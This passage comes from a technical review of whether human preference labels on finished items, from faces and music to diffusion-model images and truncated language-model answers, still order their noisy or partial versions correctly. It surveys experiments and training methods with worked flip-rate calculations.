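If the ratings are normally distributed with correlation r, the share of pairs whose order flips is arccos(r)/π, which gives about 11%. The same calculation for the first experiment gives about 14% to 18% across the three kinds of degradation. The estimate for the one-third photographs is no higher than the other two, although that degradation raised ratings the most.

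These flip rates are probably too high. Different people rated the original and incomplete photographs, so some pairs would have switched order by chance even if both groups had seen the same pictures. The estimates also compare averages over many people who rated one face at a time, so they may not match the choices one person would make between two faces.

Zhang, Cao and Zhou (2019), in *Less Is More*, covered faces with sunglasses, masks or hands. Participants first rated the attractiveness of the visible parts, then predicted how attractive the whole face would be. Both ratings were higher on average than those of the uncovered faces, and the size of the differences depended on how attractive the face was. The two tasks correspond to judging an unfinished item as it is now and judging it as it will be when finished.

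### Excerpts and endings

People form opinions about music within a second. In *Rapid Timing of Musical Aesthetic Judgments* (Belfi, Kasdan and colleagues, 2018), participants heard excerpts lasting from a quarter of a second to ten seconds and rated how much they liked each on a nine-point scale. Listeners made accurate judgements within 750 milliseconds for classical music and jazz, and within 500 milliseconds for electronic music. Familiarity slowed listeners down but made them more accurate overall. When listeners continuously rated 60-second excerpts, their ratings of the most-liked and least-liked pieces diverged within three seconds.

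This suggests that a short excerpt contains much of what people like or dislike about a longer one. But the participants rated excerpts one at a time instead of choosing between two, so the results don't give a flip rate. Telling the most-liked pieces from the least-liked ones is also an easy case, because the gaps in liking are large. *Emotion in Motion* describes a related experiment in which Bigand, Filipic and Lalitte (2005) asked people to group excerpts by the emotions they provoked. People who heard one second of each piece formed similar groups to those who heard up to 250 seconds. This shows that one second is enough to recognise a piece's emotional character, but people can like one sad piece much more than another.

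An early excerpt is a poor guide to how people will rank the whole experience when the ending changes their judgment. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds as the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

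Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. In a replication, 24 of 37 did. Both experiments measured preference order directly. The choice depended on how the ending felt. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell clearly during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

The two trials were the same for the first 60 seconds, so the preference came entirely from the part of the longer trial that truncation would remove. Kahneman and colleagues explain such choices by a peak-and-end pattern, in which people judge an episode by roughly the average of its worst and last moments and give little weight to its length. In an earlier study, people judged a series of discomfort ratings of 2, 5, 8 and 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5 and 8 alone.

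Truncation can reverse an order under this rule. The peak and end of the series 2, 5, 8, 4 average 6, and those of the series 2, 5, 7 average 7, so people should prefer the first series. If the first series is cut off after its third rating, its average rises to 8, so people who had seen only that much should prefer the second.

Kahneman and colleagues regard the preference for the longer trial as a mistake. They doubt that students would have kept their hand in the water if someone had offered them a towel after 60 seconds. If they are right, a judgement made partway through could reflect people's interests better than the clean label.

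### What people compare in a fragment

Someone who sees only part of an action can judge what has happened so far or where it is heading. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested which of these explains people's choices. They taught online workers the rules of a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, losing points as it moves and earning 50 for reaching its destination. The workers then compared short fragments of driving. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

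The usual assumption is that people add up the points within each fragment. Knox and colleagues proposed that people respond to *regret*, which measures how far the driving falls short of the best possible. When moves have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [points in the fragment + V(end)],

where V is the highest total that the van could still earn from a position. Suppose two vans start five moves from the destination and each move costs one point, except the last, which earns 50. One van moves two steps closer and the other two steps away. Both lose 2 points, so adding up points gives a tie. But the first van can still earn 48 points and the second only 44. From a starting value of 46, their regrets are 0 and 4.

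For fragments with the same starting point, ranking by regret gives the same order as ranking by expected value, assuming the best possible driver takes over when each fragment ends. The difference from ranking by the score so far matters most just before something goes wrong. In one of Knox and colleagues' illustrations, one car is speeding towards a wall when its fragment ends, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the better score so far, but a viewer who looks ahead would prefer the second.

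Regret predicted the workers' choices better than summed points did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. The advantage was small: the regret model typically gave the recorded choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed points and 50% for guessing. With the difference in points held fixed, people still tended to prefer the fragment that improved the van's position more.

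Because people can only predict what comes next from their own beliefs, *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models their choices as based on the reward so far plus the value they expect to follow. For example, readers comparing half-written answers might prefer a different opening if they expect a skilled writer to continue it than if they expect a weak model to.

The way researchers ask also changes how people rank the items. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to different versions of the van task. For each fragment, 39 people saw the points total, 43 saw the regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. People who saw either quantity made choices more consistent with it, although nobody told them to use it. Training people to calculate one of the two quantities had a similar effect,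 with ten people per group. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not others.

When participants learned the method in one game and then judged another, training on points still worked but training on regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret, which is harder, tired people out. The judged order of fragments therefore depends partly on the instructions and the display, even when people know exactly what the task rewards. Neither van study compared people's choices between fragments with the same people's choices between complete journeys, so we can't tell from these studies how often the order reverses.

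### Information missing from one item

The same amount of noise can hide different things in two images, and two truncated answers can differ in what they cover. People then have to compare items that are each missing different information.

In *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974) asked participants to predict how far apart the college grades of two imaginary high-school students would be, for a series of pairs. Both students in a pair had a score on one attribute, such as English skills. Each also had a score that was missing for the other, such as mathematical aptitude for one and motivation for the other. Participants gave an attribute more weight when both students had a score on it, and warning them against this did not reduce the effect. Slovic and MacPhillamy's explanation is that two scores on the same attribute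 are easier to compare than scores on different ones. A large enough change in weights would reverse the order of some pairs, but the study measured only the weights, not how often the order changed.

Kivetz and Simonson (2000), in *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*, showed that the extra weight on shared attributes can also lead to cycles. In a series of studies, about 3,000 people at an airport and a science museum chose between or rated products such as health clubs and portable computers, with some of the information missing. The scores in this example are invented, but the pattern of gaps follows their health-club problem:

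| Club | Equipment | Price | Driving time | Total with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 9 (hidden) | 21 |
| B | 6 (hidden) | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| C | 8 | 3 (hidden) | 4 | 15 |

Higher scores are better, so with full information the order is A, B, C. With the gaps, each pair of clubs has visible scores for only one shared attribute. A beats B on price, B beats C on driving time, and C beats A on equipment. Every club's visible scores add up to 12, so even slight extra weight on the shared attribute produces a cycle.

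Kivetz and Simonson found that missing information often led to such intransitive choices, and that people interpreted the gaps in ways that favoured whichever option was better on the attribute given for both. Someone who preferred A to B might dismiss A's unknown driving time as unimportant, then treat the same gap as a reason to choose C over A. People who considered how important each attribute was before choosing were less susceptible, as were those who enjoy thinking problems through.

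These studies did measure order. If a person ranks the complete items consistently, a cycle among the incomplete ones must contradict that ranking on at least one of the three pairs, so a cycle proves that the order has changed even without data on choices between the complete items. When different people judge the different pairs, however, a cycle in the totals could partly reflect differences in taste, so Kivetz and Simonson also had some people judge all three pairs. They consider this test conservative because people who remember their earlier choices may try to be consistent.

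### Text that changes length

Length can determine which of two texts people prefer. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that a language model had written to three standards: excellent, good and intermediate. The lawyers preferred the document written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time, but that document was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons.

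To separate the two, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker document so that it exceeded the excellent one by about as much as it had previously fallen short. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version would have about 1,400. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged the new pairs, for a total of 300 judgements matched to their earlier ones:

| Comparison | Excellent document preferred before | Excellent document preferred after |
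|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 70.3% | 43.7% |

This directly measures order before and after a change to one item. The overall drop was 26.7 points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1). It is less certain that most lawyers would now prefer the weaker document. A share of 43.7% would have a margin of error of nearly 6 points even if all 300 judgements were independent, and they are not, because they came from only twelve people.

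Yang and colleagues estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the excellent documents' original advantage. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed only length, though they caution that it may have changed quality as well. A longer document may also contain more useful analysis, so preferring it isn't necessarily a bias.

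The result is relevant to truncation, although the rewriting added text and so isn't a degradation in the sense used here. If an answer won because it was longer, whether from padding or from extra analysis near the end, cutting both answers to prefixes of the same length removes the difference that decided the comparison.

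## Do labels on finished images hold for the noisy images that precede them?

The evidence on noisy images is indirect and comes mostly from developers. They train scorers or generators with labels from clean images, measure the results with automatic scorers, and infer whether the labels were right for the noisy images. The labels stay useful up to high noise levels. It is much harder to tell how many pairs people would order differently once noise is added, because none of these studies asked people to compare noisy images.

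### One label for every step

The two label-copying methods introduced earlier, Diffusion-DPO and D3PO, both date from November 2023. Diffusion-DPO learns from images that people have already compared, while D3PO generates its own pairs and can rank them with a reward model. Let wₜ and lₜ be the noisy images at noise level t that precede the winner and the loser. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, give the loss that D3PO minimises at each step:

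loss = −log logistic( β log[π(wₜ₋₁ | wₜ)/π₀(wₜ₋₁ | wₜ)] − β log[π(lₜ₋₁ | lₜ)/π₀(lₜ₋₁ | lₜ)] ).

Here π(wₜ₋₁ | wₜ) is the probability that the generator in training goes from wₜ to wₜ₋₁, and π₀ is the same probability for the starting generator. This is the DPO loss from earlier, with a single step in place of a complete answer.

The preference label applies to the trajectory as a whole. A trajectory's probability is the product of its step probabilities, so a loss for the whole trajectory would contain the sum of the step terms and could be low even if some of them favoured the loser. Liang and colleagues explain that Diffusion-DPO and D3PO use Jensen's inequality to replace this loss with separate step losses, whose average is at least as large as the trajectory loss. The derivation therefore doesn't require every noisy predecessor of the winner to be the better one, but the step losses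 still push every step in the winner's favour.

Suppose β is 1 and a trajectory has two steps. Training has raised the log-probability of the winner's step relative to the loser's by 3 on the first step but lowered it by 1 on the second. The sum is 2, so the trajectory loss is 0.13. The step version doubles each term, to 6 and −2, and averages the two losses, which gives 1.06. Almost all of that loss comes from the second step, so training keeps adjusting that step, although the label contains no information specific to it.

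A label can also be wrong about the generation steps even when it is right about the noisy images they produce. Near the end of generation, the noisy images look almost like the finished ones, so the person's choice should still apply to them. But the last steps change only detail. If the person chose an image for its layout, as with the image of the cat and the dog, training on the copied label makes the generator imitate the steps that produced the botched leg.

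Copying labels from finished images to their noisy versions still improves generators. Liang and colleagues tested SDXL, a public image generator, on GenEval, which automatically checks whether the objects, counts, colours and positions in an image match the prompt. Diffusion-DPO, which copies labels this way, raised SDXL's score from 53.4 to 59.6. GenEval mostly tests layout, which is determined in the early steps of generation and stays visible longest as noise is added.

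### Candidates from one noisy image

Liang and colleagues designed step-by-step preference optimization (SPO) to avoid copied labels, and they give two reasons. First, the labels record a general preference, which may conflict with the preference for better-looking detail that SPO is meant to teach. In one of their examples, the winner matches the prompt "a brown purse abandoned on a green bench" more closely, but the loser has cleaner detail. Second, they argue that two images from separate trajectories differ so much in layout that a generator can learn little about detail from comparing them. Both reasons would apply even if noise never reversed anyone's preference.

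SPO starts from one noisy image and runs the next denoising step four times with different random noise, producing four slightly cleaner candidates with nearly the same layout. The candidates that a scorer rates highest and lowest become the training pair, and SPO continues from one of the four at random.

The scorer is adapted from PickScore, a reward model trained on the human choices in Pick-a-Pic. It takes the noise level as an extra input and scores the one-step estimate of the finished picture. Liang and colleagues trained it on noisy Pick-a-Pic pairs with labels inherited from the finished images.

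SPO thus replaces one transfer assumption with another. It also assumes that a scorer trained on pairs that usually differ in layout can rank candidates with the same layout. Because the scorer learns from hundreds of thousands of pairs, occasional wrong labels do little harm. But if noise reverses the preferences for a whole class of pairs, the scorer learns the wrong order for that class.

Liang and colleagues tested how much the scorer matters by training Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older public generator, with three versions of it:

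| Scorer used during training | Average PickScore of the resulting images |
|---|---|
| None (the original generator) | 20.53 |
| PickScore, trained only on clean images | 20.28 |
| Scorer trained on noisy pairs, without the noise level as an input | 21.19 |
| Scorer trained on noisy pairs, with the noise level as an input | 21.43 |

Applying the scorer for finished images to unfinished ones left the generator slightly worse than before, even by that scorer's own measure. Training on noisy pairs that kept the labels of the finished images improved the generator instead. The three trained versions rank in the same order on three other automatic scores. For images, keeping the labels is therefore better supported than reusing the scorer, though both depend on the same human choices.

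Because SPO's candidates share a starting point, they hardly differ in layout, so the model can't learn much about layout from comparing them. SPO raised SDXL's GenEval score only to 55.2, well short of Diffusion-DPO's 59.6. With SDXL, the candidates also differed so little after one step that the scorer's choices became ambiguous, so Liang and colleagues ran each candidate for four steps before comparing them.

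### Winners that are worse in some respect

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* introduces latent preference optimization (LPO), which also compares candidates generated from the same noisy image. Its scorer is built from an image generator, so it can score noisy images directly instead of relying on blurry one-step estimates. LPO's developers trained the scorer on Pick-a-Pic pairs, adding equally strong noise to both images in a pair and keeping the original label. They expect this to fail in the case described at the start, where the winner has better detail but matches the prompt less well.

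To show that such conflicts are common, they scored the images in Pick-a-Pic with three automatic tools. The Aesthetic Score measures how good an image looks regardless of the prompt, while the CLIP Score and VQAScore measure how well it matches the prompt. Nearly half of the winning images had a lower Aesthetic Score than the images they beat. About 40% had a lower CLIP Score, and about 40% had a lower VQAScore. Over 70% had a lower Aesthetic Score, a lower CLIP Score or both.

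These figures measure conflict between attributes, not flips, because nobody compared the noisy versions of these pairs. Many of the conflicts also wouldn't cause a flip. A winner with a good layout and poor detail counts towards the 70%, but noise hides the poor detail first, as in the earlier derivation with fading attributes.

Weak scorers could produce similar figures without any real conflict. If two scorers picked at random, at least one would rank the winner lower in 75% of pairs. On held-out Pick-a-Pic pairs, the Aesthetic Score matches people's choices 54% of the time, not much better than random, and the CLIP Score matches them 62% of the time. If their errors were independent, at least one would rank the winner lower in 1 − 0.54 × 0.62, or about 67%, of pairs.

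LPO's developers reasoned that a winner that is ahead in every respect is more likely to stay ahead under noise. This is the dominance condition from earlier, with automatic scores standing in for the attributes. They tried three filters on the 511,840 pairs that had a winner, then used each resulting scorer to train Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Pairs used to train the scorer | Number of pairs | Aesthetic Score | GenEval | PickScore |
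|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original generator) | – | 5.47 | 42.6 | 20.56 |
| All pairs | 511,840 | 5.77 | 45.7 | 21.49 |
| Winner not behind on any score | 101,573 | 6.39 | 45.8 | 21.61 |
| Winner up to 0.5 behind on aesthetics only | 168,539 | 5.95 | 48.4 | 21.69 |
| Winner up to 1 behind on aesthetics only | 201,885 | 5.75 | 48.6 | 21.47 |

The middle filter, which they adopted, discards two thirds of the pairs and still gives better results than using all of them. But the unfiltered labels already produce about four fifths of the total gain in PickScore and half the gain in GenEval, so any reversals they contain did not prevent the scorer from learning.

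The strictest filter did not work best, although it should have if reversed labels were the main problem, since it comes closest to dominance. It produced a scorer that mostly rewarded looks and gave little weight to the prompt. Its score gaps had a correlation of 0.49 with gaps in the Aesthetic Score and only 0.10 with gaps in the CLIP Score. With the loosest filter, the correlations were −0.12 and 0.45. These correlations come from images without noise, so the filters changed the scorer's criteria even where no label could have flipped. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of removing reversed labels from the effect of changing those criteria. Applying the filter only at high noise levels would be a more direct test.

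### Is the label or the scorer to blame at high noise?

SPO and LPO give opposite answers about very noisy images. Each trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on different ranges of noise, on a scale from 0 for a clean image to 1,000 for pure noise, and reported the average PickScore of the results. The original model scores about 20.5 in both papers.

| Noise levels used in training | SPO | LPO |
|---|---|---|
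| 0 to about 200 | 20.61 | 20.46 |
| 250 to about 500 | 20.60 | 20.76 |
| 500 to about 750 | 20.43 | 20.95 |
| 0 to about 750 | 21.43 | 21.02 |
| 750 to about 950 | not tested | 21.54 |
| The whole range | 19.77 | 21.69 |

(The ranges differ slightly. SPO's first one, for example, ends at 250 and LPO's at 200.)

Including the noisiest steps in SPO training made the generator worse than it was before any training, so Liang and colleagues treat all images above level 750 as tied. But in LPO these steps are the most valuable, and training on them alone works nearly as well as training on all steps.

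Both scorers learned from the same human choices, with labels on finished images applied to the noisy images that preceded them. If most labels were wrong above level 750, LPO should have failed there too. More likely, SPO's scorer can't accurately score the very blurry one-step estimates at those levels. LPO's filter may explain part of the difference, but a generator trained with the unfiltered version of LPO's scorer still reached 21.49 over the whole range.

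This is the best evidence that labels on finished images remain useful at high noise, and it fits the idea that layout survives noise and often determines which image people choose. But it is evidence only of an average benefit, because a scorer can improve a generator considerably while ordering a large minority of pairs wrongly.

### The value of an image that isn't finished

Ren and colleagues object to label copying on different grounds. Many samplers, the programs that carry out the generation steps, add fresh noise at each step, so one noisy image can turn into many different pictures. Ren and colleagues treat generation as a series of decisions with a reward r only at the end. The value of a noisy image is then the average reward over all the ways of finishing it:

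value(xₜ) = E[ r(x₀) | xₜ ].

The expected-value order ranks noisy images by the average reward of the finished images they could produce. A label copied from a pair of finished images can differ from this order, because each finished image is a single draw from the possible outcomes. Suppose noisy image A leads to an average reward of 5.2 and B to an average of 5.0, and the remaining steps add independent normal variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each. A then yields the better image 61% of the time, and the copied label puts B first the other 39%.

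Such errors are less serious than a reversal caused by fading attributes, because they are random. If a developer finished A and B many times, most of the labels would favour A. Ren and colleagues' argument therefore shows that copied labels are unreliable one at a time, but not that they mislead on average. (Lopsided outcomes, as with the openings P and Q, are an exception.)

Ren and colleagues also show pairs of images that two automatic scorers rank one way when noisy and the opposite way when finished. They don't report how often this happens. They scored each noisy image by estimating the finished image from it in one step, so a reversal may come from chance in the remaining denoising steps or from an error in the estimate.

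Ren and colleagues checked the estimate by finishing each of 100 noisy images in 100 different ways and comparing the average Aesthetic Score of the results with the score of the one-step estimate. With the original generator, the average error was 5.5% at step 12 of 20 (counting down to the finished image), 3.8% at step 8 and 1.3% at step 4. They consider this too small to disturb the order of two candidates. But scores average about 5.8, so a 5.5% error is roughly 0.3 points, which could exceed the difference between two images that were identical one step earlier. The order would survive if both estimates were wrong by a similar amount, which is plausible for such similar images, but Ren and colleagues didn't test this. They also trained at steps 20 and 16, where the images are noisiest, but don't report the error at those steps.

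Even a perfect scorer would rank the same two trajectories differently at different steps. The value of a noisy image is the average of the values it could have one step later, so value has no general tendency to rise or fall along a trajectory. It goes up after a lucky step and down after an unlucky one. Suppose two trajectories start with equal value and every step adds the same amount of independent, normally distributed variation. The share of pairs whose order after a fraction f of the steps is the opposite of the final order is then arccos(√f)/π:

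| Share of steps completed | Pairs in the opposite of their final order |
|---|---|
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 17% |

In real generators, the steps don't contribute equally. The preference order settles earlier than this if people care mostly about layout, and later if they care mostly about detail.

A deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise, changes the picture completely. The initial noise then fixes the finished image, so each noisy image on the trajectory has only one possible outcome, and its value is the final reward. For such trajectories, label copying is exactly right about both the expected-value order and the win-probability order, even at the start, when both images are pure noise and no viewer could tell which is better. (This doesn't apply to noisy images made by adding noise to a finished picture, since the generator may turn those into something else.)

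### The problem of different parents

Ren and colleagues' other objection would hold even if every label were right. In each step, the generator predicts an average next image, μ(xₜ), and adds random noise to it. The step loss moves the prediction μ(wₜ) towards wₜ₋₁ and the prediction μ(lₜ) away from lₜ₋₁. But one network makes both predictions. If adjusting it shifts both by about the same amount, the overall push is in the direction

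(wₜ₋₁ − lₜ₋₁) + ( μ(lₜ) − μ(wₜ) ).

The first part correctly points from the loser to the winner, but the second part opposes it by pointing from the predicted winner to the predicted loser.

Suppose each image is a single number. The generator predicts 10 on the winner's trajectory and 4 on the loser's, and the random noise adds 1 to the first and 2 to the second, so the next images are 11 and 6. The winner is higher by 5, but the push subtracts the gap of 6 between the predictions, giving 5 − 6 = −1, which is towards lower values. Only the difference between the two random draws is left. The label has little to do with those draws, because the winner won mainly on the gap between 10 and 4.

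If both candidates come from the same noisy image, the two predictions are identical and the second part is zero. The push is again the difference between the random draws, but now the label is a comparison of those same draws. This is a reason to use shared starting points regardless of whether preferences survive noise.

The more similarly the network responds to the two inputs, the more complete the cancellation. Ren and colleagues work out what follows when the responses are the same, but they don't measure how often the responses are close to that. Their experiments suggest that the effect is real. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise the Aesthetic Score, which started at 5.79. Ranking the noisy images at each step instead of copying the final label raised it to 6.40. Their full method, TailorPO, which also gives both candidates the same starting image, raised it to 6.69. D3PO,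 which copies labels, reached 6.46 in their main comparison.

Correcting the labels without a shared starting image did no better than leaving them uncorrected. The comparison is loose because the figure for D3PO is an average of three runs, while the others come from runs with one fixed random seed. Still, it suggests that wrong labels were not the main thing that limited D3PO's performance.

### Accuracy at different noise levels

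*DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a scorer can predict the labels given to clean images as the images get noisier. Its scorer, like LPO's, is built from an image generator. The researchers trained it on 1.4 million labelled pairs, adding noise to the images at random levels and keeping the labels. On a test set of human choices, it agreed with people 74.0% of the time on clean images, 73.0% at noise level 500 and 65.1% at level 750.

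Information about the clean choice therefore survives almost intact up to noise level 500, and much of it remains at 750. Light noise can help a scorer, as it did with DiNa-LRM. LPO's larger scorer is right 67.4% of the time on clean images and 69.3% at level 200.

A fall in accuracy isn't enough to determine the flip rate, even for the scorer's own order. Accuracy drops by 8.9 points between the clean images and level 750, so the scorer's order must have flipped on at least 8.9% of pairs. With these two accuracies, the share could be as high as 61% if some flips corrected earlier mistakes.

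The figures are also compatible with very different rates at which people's preferences flip. Noise may have made the better image harder to identify without flipping any preferences. Alternatively, if 18.5% of the pairs had flipped, a judge who matched people's ordering of the noisy images with 74% accuracy, the same as the scorer's on clean ones, would agree with 65.1% of the clean labels.

Zhang and colleagues used the scorer in two ways. One is a search in which the program creates several candidates from the current noisy image at each step and continues from the one with the highest score. With six candidates, the finished images scored 9.49 on HPSv3, an automatic measure of human preference, compared with 8.95 without the search, but generation took 9.8 seconds instead of 2.9. Choosing the best of three finished images would take about as long, and Zhang and colleagues don't report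 how well that works.

The other use is in reinforcement learning, where a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates a group of images for one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO for image generators usually gives every step the finished image's score, which is also label copying, except that the labels are scores rather than winners. The original generator scored 8.95 on HPSv3. Training with copied scores raised this to 10.07, and training with a separate score for each step instead raised it to 10.28, so the copied scores were enough to produce most of the improvement.

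### High correlations and frequent flips

*Know Your Step* (Yue, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from scoring each step, using a method called TAFS-GRPO. The method makes a complete picture in one step, adds noise to it, and makes a new picture from the result, repeating this with less noise each time until it has made four pictures. An ordinary scorer can then judge the second, third and fourth. Training on all three scores produced images with an average PickScore of 22.46, compared with 21.77 for training on the last score alone and 21.68 for the original generator.

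Yue and colleagues justify the early scores by comparing them with the final score across 1,000 prompts. The second picture's PickScore had a correlation of 0.68 with the fourth's, and the third picture's had a correlation of 0.84. With the CLIP Score, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.88.

These are strong correlations, but they allow many flips. By the formula used earlier for faces, if two sets of scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.84, about 18% of pairs change order between them. With a correlation of 0.68, about 26% do. Flips are also concentrated in close pairs. If r is the correlation and d is the final gap between two images, in standard deviations of the scores, the chance that the early order was the opposite is

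Φ( −rd / √(2(1 − r²)) ).

| Final gap between the images | Chance of opposite early order, r = 0.84 | Chance of opposite early order, r = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 46% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 37% |
| 1 | 14% | 26% |
| 2 | 1% | 9% |

Early scores are a good guide to which of two images will finish higher when their final scores are far apart, and these pairs make the correlation high. When the final scores are nearly equal, early scores are barely better than chance. A developer can therefore rely on early scores to separate good images from bad ones, but not to pick the better of two good images.

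The close pairs matter most for methods that compare candidates from the same noisy image, because these candidates differ very little. LPO reduces the problem by training on the best and worst of four candidates only when their scores differ by more than a set amount. Methods without such a threshold rely on making many thousands of choices, which helps even if each choice is only slightly better than random.

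A developer needs to rank images for the same prompt, and the correlations for that task may be lower than 0.68 and 0.84. Yue and colleagues calculated those figures across prompts, and some prompts probably get high scores at every stage because they are easy. If half of the variation in scores came from such lasting differences between prompts, an overall correlation of 0.68 would mean a correlation of only 0.36 among images for one prompt, and the flip rate would rise from 26% to 38%. The same automatic scorer also produced both sets of scores, so any lasting quirk in it raises the correlation without making the early ranking closer to a human one.

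### Discarding images before they are finished

The most practical way to test an early ranking is to use it to decide which images to finish. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, Guimarães and Perona (2026) start eight images from different random noise. They keep the best four after a quarter of the steps and the best two halfway through, then finish those two and choose the better one. The generator does as much computation as it would to finish four images. To rank the images, they apply ImageReward, an automatic scorer of human preference, to a one-step estimate of each finished image.

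Guimarães and Perona then recruited 249 online annotators to judge whether finished images matched their prompts. Three annotators rated each of the 8,295 images. Each table entry covers 553 prompts and gives the share of images that a majority considered a match.

| Generator | One image | Best of four finished images | Progressive Seed Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 43.1% | 59.4% | 62.4% |
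| SDXL | 53.1% | 68.2% | 71.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 78.7% | 83.1% | 84.1% |

With all three generators, early pruning beats finishing four images, but only by one to three points. If the images for each entry were independent samples, each difference would have a margin of error of four to six points. The consistency across generators is encouraging, but the true advantage could plausibly be close to zero.

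The annotators saw only finished images, so their ratings don't show how often pruning discards the image that would have turned out best. Guimarães and Perona measure a related quantity they call regret, which is how much lower the chosen image scores than the best of all eight would have if the program had finished every one. Regret falls as the number of starting images grows. But it can be low even if pruning often discards the best image, because early rankings fail on close pairs, and losing the best image adds almost no regret when another is nearly as good.

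Their average scores allow a rough estimate of how much pruning loses. If the scores of different images for one prompt are normally distributed, the best of four should be 1.03 standard deviations above the average, and the best of eight 1.42. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average ImageReward score was −0.16 and the best of four scored 0.66, so the best of eight should score about 0.97. Pruning reached 0.83, which covers a little over half the gap between the best of four and the best of eight. By the same calculation, it covered about half the gap with SDXL and 40% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. If the scores have a ceiling, the best of eight would score lower than this estimate, and pruning would come closer to it.

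The scorer causes all of this loss. Guimarães and Perona use a deterministic sampler, so each image's final quality is fixed from the start. The program drops the wrong image only because the one-step estimate doesn't yet show the difference in quality.

They expect pruning to help less when quality depends on fine detail, which appears late. With SDXL, their method scored highest of the nine they compared on matching the prompt, but three other search methods scored higher on HPSv2, a measure of general preference that also reflects how an image looks. An early ranking can thus be good enough for judging what a picture contains but a poor guide to how well it is drawn.

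## Do labels on complete answers hold for their opening words?

Noise degrades a whole image but hides fine detail first, so one can guess which preferences it will reverse. The effect of truncating an answer is harder to guess, because truncation leaves the opening intact and removes the rest, which may be padding, the main argument or a serious mistake. Published figures for how often openings keep the order of the complete answers range from under 45% to 98.9%, mostly because researchers cut the answers at different points and compared the openings in different ways.

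### Scores that training leaves open

Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained only on complete answers can give a prefix any score. They treat an answer's score as the sum of contributions from its tokens. Training determines the total but not how it is divided among the tokens. If a three-token answer scores 3, the contributions could be 1, 1 and 1, or 0, 0 and 3, or 5, −9 and 7. The training loss is the same in all three cases, but the score after two tokens is 2, 0 or −4.

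Their main example is a score that stays at zero until the last token. In reward-guided generation, the program chooses each token by adding a multiple of the prefix's score to the token's log-probability under the language model. If every unfinished prefix scores zero, the program makes the same choices as the unguided model until the last token.

In practice, reward models learn from complete answers of many lengths, and the opening of a long answer can look much like a short complete one, so the models will probably give the two related scores. Rashid and colleagues ran a small test with 40 pairs of human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They cut ten pairs to 25% of their length, ten to 50% and ten to 75%, and left ten whole. Two people then picked the summary in each pair that looked more promising to complete. Leaving out ties, a reward model trained on full summaries agreed with their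 choices on 80% of the whole pairs, but on 50%, 43% and 50% of the cut pairs, from shortest to longest.

With only ten pairs per length, part of that drop could be chance. The test is unusual in having people judge cut text, but it compares their judgments with a reward model's, not with the labels on the complete summaries, so it doesn't give a flip rate.

### What a scorer learns from cut answers

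To fix this, Rashid and colleagues train the scorer on truncated answers, each of which keeps the label of the full answer. The gap between two prefix scores then gives the probability that the first prefix belongs to the winning answer. In their proof, minimizing the training loss brings the model's probabilities as close as possible to those in the data, and a "sufficiently expressive" model can match them exactly.

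A large network isn't enough to meet that condition, because it gives each prefix only one score, as the cycle among the openings K, L and M showed. The condition can also fail without a cycle. If answers that open with A beat those that open with B 60% of the time, and answers that open with B beat those that open with C 60% of the time, the scores imply 69% for A against C, even if the true figure is 55%.

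Training also compares only prefixes of the same length. Adding 5 to the score of every 20-token prefix would leave the loss unchanged, so the scores can't show whether an answer improved between its tenth and twentieth tokens. This doesn't matter when a program chooses the next token, because all the candidates have the same length.

To test the remedy, Rashid and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, an older language model, to summarize Reddit posts, and rated the summaries with a separate reward model. Unguided summaries averaged −0.11. Guidance from a reward model trained on complete summaries raised the average to 1.57, and guidance from one trained on cut summaries raised it to 2.06. The model trained on cut summaries had an extra round of training, which may explain part of its lead. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot conversations with human preference labels, the best averages for the two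 approaches were −0.97 and −0.88, respectively, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Judging an opening as it stands

Xie and colleagues also used HH-RLHF. They used full-answer reward models to score the openings of both answers in each pair. The labelled winner's opening got the higher score in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. Their score consistency condition would need 100%, because it requires openings of every length to keep the order of the complete answers. That is a strict standard, since reward models also disagree with people about complete answers.

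The language models GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 served as judges in place of humans. They were given both openings and told to pick the better one, ignoring length. They picked the opening of the answer labelled better less than 45% of the time when the openings were 5 tokens long, and less than 65% of the time when they were 50 tokens long.

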